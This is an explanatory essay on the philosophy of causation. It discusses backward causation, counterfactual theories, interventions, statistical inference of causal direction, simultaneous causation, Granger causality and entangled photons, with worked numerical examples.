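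Someone could challenge the chief to dance after observers have reported that the hunters were cowardly. If he dances, dancing doesn't seem to ensure bravery. If he finds that his legs won't move, the hunters' bravery seems to make dancing possible, which would mean causation runs forwards. But Dummett notes a third outcome, in which the chief dances and later learns that the observers had lied. If this happened often enough, and on most other occasions some unrelated accident stopped him from dancing, he could reasonably keep believing that his dancing makes the hunters brave.

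But the chief can't consistently believe that dancing is always in his power, that it is correlated with the hunters' past bravery, and that he can always find out whether they were brave regardless of whether he intends to dance. Dummett concludes that to keep believing he can affect the past, the chief would have to give up the third belief. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that the chief need not give up even this, and that bringing about the past is no more problematic than bringing about the future.

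If either of them is right, the rule that causes don't come after their effects is not a truth of logic. People have good reason to accept the rule for barometers and drugs, because nobody has a record like the chief's, but that reason is inductive. According to Kleinberg, Huw Price has argued that some quantum theories must allow the future to affect the past.

### How people use time order

Children grasp in their second year that causes must come before their effects, according to *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023). Adults rely on time order so heavily that it can mislead them. In 2006 the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman showed people how a virus spread among four connected computers. They warned participants that the virus could take a variable time to appear, so the computers might not have caught it in the order in which it appeared.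 Participants could also see which computers tended to have the virus together. Most still chose connections that matched the order of appearance, even though the frequencies supported different ones. *The order of things* (2014) reports that people do this even when the results of interventions contradict the order.

That was a mistake in the experiment, but the habit behind it is sensible, because delays in daily life are rarely so irregular, and it takes many observations to estimate a frequency but only one to see what came first. In *Beyond covariation*, Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues (2007) argue that people usually guess at a causal structure from cues such as time order, their own actions and what they already know, then use frequencies to check the guess.

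Time order may also partly explain why people identify causes better by acting than by watching. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) had some participants watch a causal chain and others intervene in it. Those who intervened identified the right structure more often, and further experiments showed that better information did not fully explain this. Lagnado and Sloman suggest that what people see after they act is a more reliable guide to the real order of events than what they see when they only watch.

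The exact timing of events can reveal more than their order. Suppose that whenever someone presses a button, a lamp lights and then a buzzer sounds. In three trials, the lamp lights 1, 3 and 2 seconds after the press. If the buzzer sounds 5, 7 and 6 seconds after the press, it always comes 4 seconds after the lamp, so the lamp probably triggers it. If the buzzer always sounds 6 seconds after the press, the button probably triggers it directly. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Time in causal structure learning*, found that people can use these timing differences to distinguish the two structures, even though the order of events is the same in both.

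Sometimes people's beliefs about causes determine the order they think they see. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed people a display like Michotte's, but with three objects, one of which started to move before the object that seemed to launch it. Viewers reported that the launch came before that movement. When later asked to pick out the clip they had seen, they preferred one in which the events did happen in that order. Here the causal belief came before the perceived order, as Kant might have expected, whereas Hume assumed that people observe the order first. This is one brief illusion, however, and people can easily order events that they don't think are causally related, such as two strangers entering a shop.

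### What would have happened otherwise?

In 1973 the American philosopher David Lewis developed Hume's remark that without the cause the effect would never have existed into a theory of causation based on counterfactual dependence. An event E depends on a separate event C if E would not have happened had C not happened. This seems to be a simple way to tell which event is the cause. For example, the storm depends on the drop in pressure because there would have been no storm without it.

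But people can also reason backwards. They may say that if the storm had not come, the pressure must not have dropped, so the drop depends on the storm. They may also say that if the needle had stayed up, the pressure must have stayed up, so there would have been no storm. By this reasoning the needle causes the storm. Mackie's INUS conditions failed for a similar reason in the case of the factory hooters.

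Lewis excluded such reasoning by specifying how to imagine that the needle had not fallen. On his account, the past stays as it was until just before the needle fell, a tiny departure from the laws of nature holds the needle up, and then the laws hold again. The pressure has still dropped, so the storm still comes, and it therefore does not depend on the needle. Likewise, a tiny departure that prevented the storm would not change the earlier drop in pressure.

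This gives the right answers, but seems to do so by assuming that the past is fixed and the future isn't. In 1979 Lewis replied that the asymmetry is a fact about our world. A tiny change is enough to make events depart from their actual course, but it would take an enormous one to bring them back, because every event leaves countless traces, such as reflected light and memories, and all of them would need correcting.

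Adam Elga showed in 2001 that this reply fails. Suppose someone cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and consider the state of the kitchen at 8:05. The basic laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, so one can calculate backwards from that state to the whole egg. But the egg returns to its shell in this calculation only if its molecules move in perfect coordination. If one first changes the motion of a few molecules slightly, the calculation leads instead to a very strange past in which nobody cracked an egg. That past needs only a tiny departure from the laws at 8:05 to join the actual course of events, including all the traces of the cracked egg.

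Dependence also misses some causes. Papineau describes a smoker who got lung cancer from smoking but would otherwise have got it from exposure to asbestos. Smoking caused her cancer, even though whether she got cancer did not depend on her smoking.

Even where the test gives the right answer, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Someone who believes that falling barometer needles cause storms will sincerely say that there would have been no storm if the needle had not fallen.

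### Changing a flagpole and changing its shadow

People can often try out a change instead of imagining it. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow on level ground whose length depends on the sun's angle above the horizon:

length of shadow = height of pole / tan(angle of sun)

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Surveyors use the equation relating the two lengths in reverse, to calculate a height from a shadow. Time order is little help in showing which is the cause, because the shadow responds to a change in the pole within a ten-millionth of a second.

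Interventions distinguish cause from effect. If someone saws 2 metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres. If someone shines a lamp on the last 2 metres of the shadow, it also shrinks to 8 metres, but the pole remains 10 metres high. So the pole's height affects the shadow's length, and not the reverse.

The test works only with the right kind of change. Sawing the pole also shortens the shadow, and someone who treated this as an intervention on the shadow would conclude that short shadows make short poles. A suitable intervention must not affect the pole except through the shadow. It must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the pole, and leave the other connections in the system as they were. People need some causal knowledge to tell whether a change meets these conditions, but they do not need to know already whether shadows affect poles.

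Papineau stresses that ordinary actions often do not count as interventions. Parents choose whether to pay for an expensive school, but richer parents are more likely to do so. If their children also do better in exams for other reasons connected with wealth, comparing the exam results would exaggerate the effect of the school. Random assignment removes this problem, but the assignment itself may affect the outcome in another way, for instance if patients become anxious about the drug they have been assigned. Nobody can move the Moon to see what happens to the tides, so in that case people have to work out from other knowledge what would happen if someone did.

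### Two coins and a bell

Statistics can sometimes reveal direction without clocks or interventions. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The last column shows a different bell, which rings only when the coins match:

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Probability | Bell for at least one head | Bell for a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/4 | rings | rings |
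| Heads | Tails | 1/4 | rings | silent |
| Tails | Heads | 1/4 | rings | silent |
| Tails | Tails | 1/4 | silent | rings |

The bell that needs at least one head always rings if coin 1 lands heads and rings half the time if coin 1 lands tails, so it is associated with coin 1, and in the same way with coin 2. The coins are independent of each other, but they become dependent once we know the bell has rung. If coin 2 landed tails, coin 1 must have landed heads, but if coin 2 landed heads, the probability that coin 1 did too is only 1/2. The bell is a collider, like success in the example of the film actors.

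If a bell were instead the cause of two other events, the pattern would be the opposite. Suppose two forgetful porters each usually open a door when they hear a bell. The two door openings are associated overall, but they are independent among the occasions when the bell rang. So someone with a long enough record of the three events, without labels or times, could distinguish the porter case from the coin case.

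Two assumptions connect these patterns with causes. According to Reichenbach's principle, if two quantities are associated, either one causes the other or they share a common cause. Under the faithfulness assumption, quantities that are not associated have no such link.

Suppose the bell caused coin 1 to land heads. Coin 2 is associated with the bell, so it would be causally linked to coin 1 through the bell, and by faithfulness the two coins would be associated. They aren't, so the bell does not cause the result of either toss.

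Concluding that the coins cause the bell requires a further assumption, because a hidden common cause could also produce an association between a coin and the bell. In Papineau's blood pressure example, anxiety and weight are unrelated, which shows that high blood pressure does not cause anxiety. But anxiety might not cause high blood pressure either, because social class could affect both.

### Patterns that fit more than one structure

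The three-event pattern reveals direction only when two causes meet in one effect. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each write down "yes" or "no". One of them starts with a word chosen by tossing a coin, and others hear it in a whisper that they get wrong one time in ten. Three stories are possible:

- Ann whispers to Bob, who whispers to Cat.
- Cat whispers to Bob, who whispers to Ann.
- Bob whispers to both Ann and Cat.

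In each story, all three people write the same word with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and every other combination of words also has the same probability across the three stories. Ann's word is associated with Cat's, but if Bob's word is known, knowing Ann's doesn't help predict Cat's. So a record of what they wrote, however long, can't show who started.

A record of a third event might show which of two associated events is the cause. Suppose Ann and Bob write matching words because one of them whispers to the other. A passer-by sometimes shouts "yes" when Bob is choosing or hearing his word, and Bob then writes "yes". If Ann whispers to Bob, the shouting is associated with Bob's word but not with hers. If Bob whispers to Ann, it is associated with both. Statisticians have proved that some further association would settle the direction in every such case, but Papineau notes that this association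 may not exist.

The same method can show that the barometer needle doesn't cause storms. On the account in which air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storms, the needle misses a tenth of the drops in pressure. Suppose this happens because dust jams it on a tenth of days, at random. Storms then come on 34 per cent of days, whether or not the needle is jammed. On the rival account, in which the needle's fall causes the storms, they would come on only 10 per cent of jammed days and on about 37 per cent of the others. A record that includes the jams would therefore fit only one of the accounts.

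The only causal input to this inference is faithfulness, a general principle about how causes show up in frequencies. The inference uses no particular knowledge of barometers, so it qualifies Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". The philosopher James Woodward holds that associations need additional causal assumptions to settle direction, but Papineau denies that they always do.

But the principle has exceptions. In an example Papineau takes from Judea Pearl, a bell rings when two tossed coins match. The bell rings half the time whether coin 1 lands heads or tails, and the same is true of coin 2, so it depends entirely on the coins but is associated with neither. Any two of the three events are independent and together determine the third, so the record would look the same if the bell and coin 1 determined how coin 2 lands. This result depends on the coins being perfectly fair.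 If each landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the bell would ring on 60 per cent of the tosses when coin 1 landed heads and on 40 per cent when it landed tails, and the pattern would again identify the bell as the effect.

The statistical test can give the wrong answer when two influences cancel out. In 1976 Germund Hesslow pointed out that contraceptive pills can cause blood clots but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. If the two influences cancelled out exactly, women on the pill would have clots no more often than other women. Pills and clots would then be unassociated, but both would be associated with pregnancy, just as the two coins are with the first bell. Someone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that clots help determine whether women become pregnant. Exact cancellation would be a freak occurrence, as Papineau says, but approximate cancellation is a practical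 problem because researchers with a limited sample may not be able to tell a weak association from none.

### Why do these inferences work?

Pearl has called the possibility of inferring causes from statistics "a gift from the gods". Papineau thinks this possibility follows from what causation is. He used to hold that causal structure is nothing but a pattern of associations, but the pill example persuaded him that something must lie behind the pattern, since two different structures can produce the same associations.

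His condition that outside influences must be statistically independent, which gave the law of blood pressure its direction, applies to any system in which laws determine each quantity from quantities earlier in some ordering and an outside influence:

Xᵢ = F(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ stands for everything else that affects Xᵢ. X causes Y if Y descends from X in such a system. In the coin example, the two tosses are outside influences and the bell descends from both.

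Reichenbach's principle then follows mathematically. If two quantities descended from entirely separate influences, they would be independent, because the influences are independent. So if two quantities are associated, they must share an influence, which means that one descends from the other or both descend from something else. Faithfulness usually holds but can fail, because the theory allows two influences to cancel out. The theory also explains why the sea level in Venice and the price of bread need no causal link. The laws behind these trends connect each year's sea level to the previous year's and each year's bread price to the previous year's, but they don't connect the sea level to the price.

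The theory is vulnerable because independent influences are easy to invent. A hidden machine could first make the bell ring with probability 3/4. If the bell rings, the machine makes coin 1 land heads with probability 2/3. It then makes coin 2 land heads if coin 1 landed tails, and otherwise makes it land heads with probability 1/2. If the bell stays silent, the machine makes both coins land tails. Each of the four combinations still has a probability of 1/4, and all the machine's random choices are independent, but now the bell comes first and affects how the coins land. Papineau acknowledges that such systems exist on paper. He answers that some of them involve no genuine laws, and that others would fail once people considered more quantities. This is reasonable, since no such machine is attached to the coins, but independence alone then doesn't settle the direction of causation. The theory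 also has to specify which laws and influences are genuine, and Papineau leaves most of that work to his book.

Papineau's theory may explain why causes come before their effects. Dummett imagined a world that runs backwards, where intelligent trees can watch events but not intervene. An apple forms in the soil, rolls along the ground, bounces and leaps up to attach itself to a branch. The trees could not explain this by earlier events, because countless molecules in the soil would have to push the apple in the right direction at the right moments for no reason. In our world, separate influences are usually independent at the beginning of a process and become associated only through what happens later. Papineau notes that physicists use a very similar structure to explain irreversible processes, such as heat spreading through a room.

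If that is right, causal direction belongs to large systems with many independent influences, not to single interactions between particles. Papineau accepts the consequence that, in a world containing only two perfectly hard particles, a collision between them would not cause the second particle to move. Most people will feel sure that it would. He replies that we may be able to conceive of such causation, but it is impossible.

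## How is cause told from effect when both happen at the same time?

A flagpole's shadow responds to a change in the pole after a tiny delay, but some effects seem to have no delay at all. A lead ball resting on a cushion keeps a dent in it, an engine pulls a wagon along, and one end of a seesaw goes up as the other goes down. Someone who sees these things only while they are happening can't use time order to tell the cause from the effect.

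Huemer and Kovitz (2003), in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous*, discuss such cases and argue that every cause is simultaneous with its direct effect. The usual reply is that each case involves a short, unnoticed delay. The coupling between the engine and the wagon stretches slightly when the engine starts, so the wagon starts a moment later. A push on a seesaw travels through the plank at roughly the speed of sound in wood, about 4,000 metres per second, so the far end of a four-metre plank moves about a thousandth of a second after the near end. According to special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so a cause must precede any effect in a different place.

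This reply is right about the engine and the seesaw, but Huemer and Kovitz answer it by considering a single body. Newton's second law, F = ma, relates the force on a body at a given moment to its acceleration at that same moment. When two billiard balls collide, each flattens slightly. The force between them grows as they flatten, and their accelerations grow with it, without lag. The seesaw's motion is delayed because each part of the plank has to move before it can press on the next part, but force and acceleration are still simultaneous at every point along the plank.

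Huemer and Kovitz sometimes go further and say that the arrangement of a whole system at a moment determines the acceleration of each body in it. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Meso-level Objects, Powers, and Simultaneous Causation*, objects that this conflicts with relativity, because distant bodies take time to affect one another. The neutron-star signals showed this even for gravity, and Abraham notes that physicists describe it with fields, through which a force spreads over time. The simultaneity claim is therefore safe only in a local form, in which a particle responds at once to the field at its location.

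### The four-case argument

Huemer and Kovitz also argue for simultaneity from two general assumptions. One is that time is continuous, so that between any two moments there is another and no moment has a next one. The other is that nothing acts directly across a gap in time. Suppose that A is a direct cause of B and comes before it. There are four cases:

1. A and B are both instantaneous. Since they happen at different moments, some time separates them, and A acts across a gap.
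2. A and B both last for a while. If A lasts from 12:00 to 12:01 and B from 12:01 to 12:02, then A has been over for half a minute when the second half of B begins. So A directly causes at most the part of B that it borders on. The same reasoning then applies to that part, however short it is.
3. A is instantaneous and B lasts for a while. A is over before the second half of B begins, as in case 2.
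4. A lasts for a while and B is instantaneous. The first half of A is over before B happens, so A as a whole doesn't directly cause B.

Hume accepted that nothing acts across a gap, but he thought time consisted of indivisible moments, each followed directly by another. On his view, a cause can occupy one moment and its effect the next, so the argument does not apply.

Hansson Wahlberg points out that in continuous time a cause can last up to and including noon while its effect occupies every moment after noon. The two don't overlap, and no time separates them. Silva, in *Making Sense of Simultaneity*, objects that such an effect has no first moment, so nobody could say when the cause produces it. But ordinary movements begin this way. A car that is t² metres from the kerb t seconds after noon is at the kerb at noon and away from it at every later moment, so there is no first moment at which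 it has left. The real problem is that Hansson Wahlberg's proposal doesn't escape case 2, because the cause is already over at every moment of the effect, even though no gap separates it from the effect as a whole.

He also mentions a better way out, that there is always a further cause between any cause and a later effect. Then no cause is direct, just as no fraction comes immediately after one half. The four-case argument shows only that *if* there are direct causes in continuous time, they are simultaneous with their effects.

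Bertrand Russell rejected the other assumption in 1912 and concluded that if there are causes, a finite stretch of time must separate them from their effects. Clay's *Russell and the Temporal Contiguity of Causes and Effects* examines a difficulty Russell raised for this view. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake could wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. Whenever time passes between a cause and its effect, something can intervene, so the penny does not guarantee the ticket. Including everything that might interfere in the description of the cause solves this, but a cause described in that much detail will almost never happen again.

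This dilemma affects anyone who infers causes from repetition, because frequently recurring events rarely guarantee their effects, and conditions that do guarantee them rarely recur. Russell gave up the requirement that causes guarantee their effects. Silva instead argues that causes can't come before their effects, because something could always intervene. That follows only if a cause must guarantee its effect, which Anscombe denied, with good reason, in her example of infectious contact.

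### Would everything happen at once?

Hume worried that succession would disappear if every cause were simultaneous with its direct effect. It would if a chain of causes consisted of separate events, each happening at the same time as the next. But Huemer and Kovitz describe causal processes as taking time even though each force is simultaneous with the acceleration it causes. When a ball hangs on a stretched spring, the amount of stretch determines the force on the ball and its acceleration at that moment. The acceleration changes the ball's velocity only over time, and the velocity changes its position only over time. As the position changes, so do the stretch and the force.

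On this account, F = ma relates whole periods, not isolated instants. If a force of 2 newtons acts on a one-kilogram ball for three seconds, the ball gains 6 metres per second over the same three seconds.

Other replies to Hume are simpler. Hansson Wahlberg notes that some causes could be simultaneous with their effects while others come earlier. Melamedoff adds that Hume took time to be only a succession of objects, so someone who rejects that view could treat the passing of time as part of the cause.

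Some causes do seem to come before their effects, though. The ball's final speed is due partly to the push during the first second, which is over by the time the ball reaches that speed. Hansson Wahlberg raises a similar objection to Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum, who hold that all causation is simultaneous. He asks what makes later times turn out as they do if no cause ever comes before its effect. A natural answer is that a body's velocity at one moment causes its position at later ones.

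Lange (2005) finds a problem with this answer in *How Can Instantaneous Velocity Fulfill Its Causal Role?* Velocity at noon is usually defined as the value that average velocity approaches over shorter and shorter periods around noon, which include moments after noon. If velocity at noon causes the body's positions just after noon, by this definition those positions help to cause themselves. Acceleration is defined in the same way, so acceleration at noon is partly a fact about what happens just afterwards. Lange proposes that velocity is something like a disposition, a present tendency to move in a certain way. If he is right, there is again causation over time, because a tendency at noon leads to a later position. Hume was therefore wrong that simultaneous causes would abolish succession, but succession probably depends on something besides simultaneous causes.

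Another objection, from Robin Le Poidevin, starts from the principle that a cause always changes in producing its effect. Suppose billiard ball A arrives with 4 units of momentum and ball B leaves with 4. If A's arrival and B's departure were simultaneous, the balls would briefly have 8 units between them, but a collision can't change the total. Huemer and Kovitz reply that the collision takes a short time, during which A loses momentum exactly as fast as B gains it. Halfway through, each has 2 units. A's initial momentum does cause B's final momentum, but it does so indirectly and comes before it.

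Le Poidevin's other example is a ball lowered onto a cushion. The ball presses down with a force F, which compresses the cushion. The compressed cushion pushes back harder, so the ball also presses harder, with a force F + R. If all this happened at once, the ball would press with two different forces at the same moment. But a force of exactly F lasts only an instant, which is too short to compress the cushion. At that instant, it causes the *rate* at which the cushion is changing shape, and the greater force comes later.

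### Three tests without a clock

Kant, in the *Second Analogy*, says that most natural causes are simultaneous with their effects, as when a hot stove keeps a room warm. He tells cause from effect by which one follows when the other is introduced. If someone lays a ball on a smooth cushion, a hollow follows, but if the cushion already has a hollow for some other reason, "a leaden ball does not follow upon it."

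This test still relies on time order, but at an earlier stage. If a ball has always been on its cushion, the test helps only through experience of other balls and cushions. A hollow can also cause a ball to be where it is. If someone presses a fist into a mattress beside a marble, the marble may roll into the dent, and the result looks much the same whether the marble or the dent came first.

Huemer and Kovitz look instead at which factor determines the other. A falling stone and a car can both accelerate at 9.8 metres per second per second, so the acceleration doesn't determine how the surrounding bodies are arranged. The arrangement does determine the acceleration, so only the arrangement can be a sufficient cause of the other.

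The third test is intervention. Pressing a dent into the cushion by hand doesn't produce a ball.

| | What follows when one is introduced? | Which determines the other? | What happens when each is set from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and dent | The dent follows the ball | The ball determines the dent, but many things could make the same dent | Placing a ball makes a dent, but not the reverse |
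| Two ends of a seesaw | Each follows the other | Each determines the other | Moving either end moves the other |
| Force and acceleration | No one can introduce an acceleration without a force | For a given mass, each determines the other | A force produces an acceleration, and the reverse is impossible to try |

All three tests give the same answer for the ball. For the seesaw, they show only that either end can move the other. To tell which end moved the other on a particular occasion, people need to know where someone pushed, or to film the plank with a very fast camera.

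Force and acceleration are a harder case. Huemer and Kovitz explain why forces cause accelerations partly by appealing to the intuition that a push is the right sort of thing to make a body move. Their other reason concerns arrangements of bodies, which come before both force and acceleration in their account, so it doesn't settle the order of those two. The question of order arises only if F = ma does more than define the word "force". Nielsen (2019), who once wondered whether it was just a definition, says it has deep physical content. One reason to agree is that people can find the force of a stretched spring from its length, without mentioning acceleration.

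Intervention gives some support to the usual view that force causes acceleration. Someone can stretch a spring by a chosen amount, attach it to a trolley and watch the trolley accelerate. But they can't make the trolley accelerate without applying a force, so nobody can test whether an acceleration could produce a force on the same body. An acceleration can produce a force on another body, though. If a motor accelerates a lift upwards at 1 metre per second per second, the floor presses on a 70-kilogram passenger with about 756 newtons instead of 686. The lift's acceleration causes the extra force, and that force accelerates the passenger. Engineers know the direction of causation from how lifts work, because the equation is the same whether they calculate force from acceleration or acceleration from force.

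The test of which factor determines the other can also give the wrong answer. By Gauss's law, the electric field over a closed surface determines the total charge inside it. The charge inside doesn't determine the field at each point, since charges outside affect it too. So the test implies that the field causes the charge, whereas physicists think charges produce fields. They can defend this by pointing out that moving a charge changes the distant field only later, but this defense relies on time order.

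### When each depends on the other

If someone leans two playing cards against each other, each stands only because the other does. Suppose each card has weight W and makes an angle θ with the table, and friction keeps the bottom edges in place. Each then presses sideways on the other with a force of

H = W / (2 tan θ)

When two cards lean against each other, neither stands before the other does, and each would fall without the other. A record of a thousand such pairs would show that the cards always stood or fell together, but it would not identify either card's standing as the cause of the other's.

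When two cards lean against each other, a push takes a short time to travel through each card. The left card's push at one moment therefore helps to keep the right card in place slightly later, and the right card's push does the same for the left. On this description, influence passes back and forth between the cards over time without going in a circle. If each card's standing instead caused the other's at the same moment, and a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final effect, then each card's standing would be a cause of itself.

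This doesn't work at the point of contact because, by Newton's third law, the left and right cards exert equal and opposite forces on each other at the same time. The same is true of a hammer and a nail, although people usually think that the hammer acts and the nail receives the blow. Ingthorsson, in *A Powerful Particulars View of Causation*, argues that all interactions are reciprocal in this way, and that philosophers who explain causation by the powers of things have often overlooked it.

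The hammer seems to be the cause because the carpenter swung it before the contact. But which body seems to act can depend on the point of view. To someone moving along with a billiard ball, that ball is at rest and the other ball hits it. Hansson Wahlberg uses this to question whether one ball really transfers momentum to the other and not the reverse. It seems best to say that neither of the paired forces causes the other, and that both result from the bodies pressing together.

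Dependence between simultaneous events may not involve causation. Jäger's *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation* describes an imaginary world whose two halves must, by law, be mirror images. If a woman in one half had not clapped, her counterpart would not have clapped either. But the counterpart's clap already has a full set of causes in its own half, so the woman's clap did not cause it.

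Some people may doubt that such a law could exist, so Jäger also uses Gauss's law. Imagine a universe that contains only a proton and its electric field. The total charge in the universe can't change, so if the proton had been absent on Monday, there would have been no charge on Tuesday either. There would then have been no net field on Tuesday through a sphere around the proton's position, even one with a radius of a light year. Yet no influence could have crossed that distance in a day. Jäger concludes that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation. The intervention test avoids counting this dependence as causation, because people can move a charge but can't make it vanish, and moving the proton within the sphere doesn't change the net field through it.

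### Prices and quantities

In a market, price and quantity settle together. Suppose that a fish market sells Q crates a day at a price of P pounds each. On an ordinary day, buyers want 100 − 10P crates and sellers offer 10P, and the price settles where the two amounts are equal. A storm reduces the catch by 20 crates at every price, and a festival makes buyers want 20 more:

| Day | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Price | Crates sold |
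|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 − 10P | 10P | £5 | 50 |
| Storm | 100 − 10P | 10P − 20 | £6 | 40 |
| Festival | 120 − 10P | 10P | £6 | 60 |

The price is £6 on both unusual days, but sales fall on one and rise on the other. A record that mixes the two kinds of day could show a positive association between price and quantity, a negative one or none. We can't say what a higher price does to sales without specifying what raised the price.

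The storm helps because it affects the sellers and, presumably, not people's appetite for fish. Comparing stormy days with ordinary ones shows that buyers take 10 fewer crates for each £1 rise in price. The economist Philip Wright described this method in 1928. The method depends on causal knowledge about storms and appetites, as Cartwright's slogan implies.

At a fine enough time scale, events in the market happen one after another. A buyer makes an offer, a seller refuses and the buyer raises it. The daily figures don't record this exchange, so price and quantity appear to change together.

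### Records too coarse to show the order

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test in 1969 that uses time order in such records. X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X improve the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. In the simplest version, researchers fit the equation

Yₜ = a + bYₜ₋₁ + cXₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where t is the date and eₜ is the prediction error, and ask whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

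The test can fail when measurements are too far apart, as with the yearly figures for income and inflation. Suppose a coin toss each hour decides whether lamp X is on or off, and lamp Y shows whatever X showed an hour earlier. In hourly records, X's previous state predicts Y perfectly. If someone records the lamps only at noon each day, they appear unrelated, because Y at noon depends on what X showed at eleven, which nobody recorded.

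If the person instead records how many hours each lamp was on each day, the two totals have a correlation of about 0.96, because they share 23 of their 24 coin tosses. Yesterday's total for X accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in today's total for Y. A few months of records would usually be too little to detect such a small effect, so the lamps would seem to change together, with no sign of which one drives the other. If the hourly readings of X were recorded two hours late, the test would wrongly indicate that Y drives X.

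Even with frequent and accurate records, Granger's test can mislead. A barometer's falls improve the forecast of storms, so they Granger-cause storms without causing them. A long record of tides predicts the next tide so well that adding the Moon's position hardly helps, although the Moon causes the tides. Granger's test measures how well one thing helps predict another, and it is a good guide to causes only when people have other reasons to rule out common causes.

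### Entangled particles

More accurate clocks can't always show which of two associated events came first. Physicists can produce pairs of entangled photons (particles of light) and send the two photons in each pair to separate filters far apart. If both filters are at the same angle, the photons either both pass or both fail. If the angles differ by 60 degrees, this happens only a quarter of the time.

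Suppose the two measurements are 1,000 kilometres apart and happen at the same time according to clocks on Earth. Relativity implies that for a traveller flying from one place to the other at half the speed of light, the measurement at the destination happens first, by about two thousandths of a second. For a traveller going the other way, the order is reversed. As Huemer and Kovitz note, events too far apart for light to connect them have no objective order, so neither measurement can count as the cause on the grounds that it came first.

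The natural alternative is a common cause. The photons might leave their source with matching instructions for every angle. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no such explanation can account for all the predictions of quantum mechanics. A later and simpler version of his argument uses filters at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

1. The photons always agree when the angles match, so both must carry the same instruction, "pass" or "fail", for each of the three angles.
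2. There are only two possible instructions for three angles, so at least two of the angles must have the same one.
3. So whatever the instructions are, the photons agree for at least one of the three possible pairs of different angles.
4. If experimenters choose the angles at random, the photons will therefore agree at least a third of the time when the angles differ.

The actual figure is a quarter. Making the instructions partly random doesn't help, because the photons would then sometimes give different results when the angles match. Experiments have confirmed the quantum predictions many times. In a 2015 experiment, the particles were 1.3 kilometres apart, and the experimenters measured them too quickly for light to carry any influence between them.

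Bell's argument assumes that neither filter's setting affects the other photon, and that the experimenters' choices of angle are unrelated to the photons' instructions. Some physicists drop the first assumption and accept a faster-than-light influence. But turning one filter leaves the other photon's chance of passing at exactly one half, so nobody can detect the influence by intervening or use it to send a message. Others suppose that the later measurements affect the photons at their source, which is causation backwards in time.

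The pattern does disappear if experimenters replace the source with one that emits unentangled photons, so by the intervention test, preparing the pair together is a cause of the association. But in standard quantum mechanics, even complete knowledge of how the source prepared the photons leaves their results associated. The preparation is therefore a common cause that fails to screen off its effects from each other, which Reichenbach's principle requires it to do.
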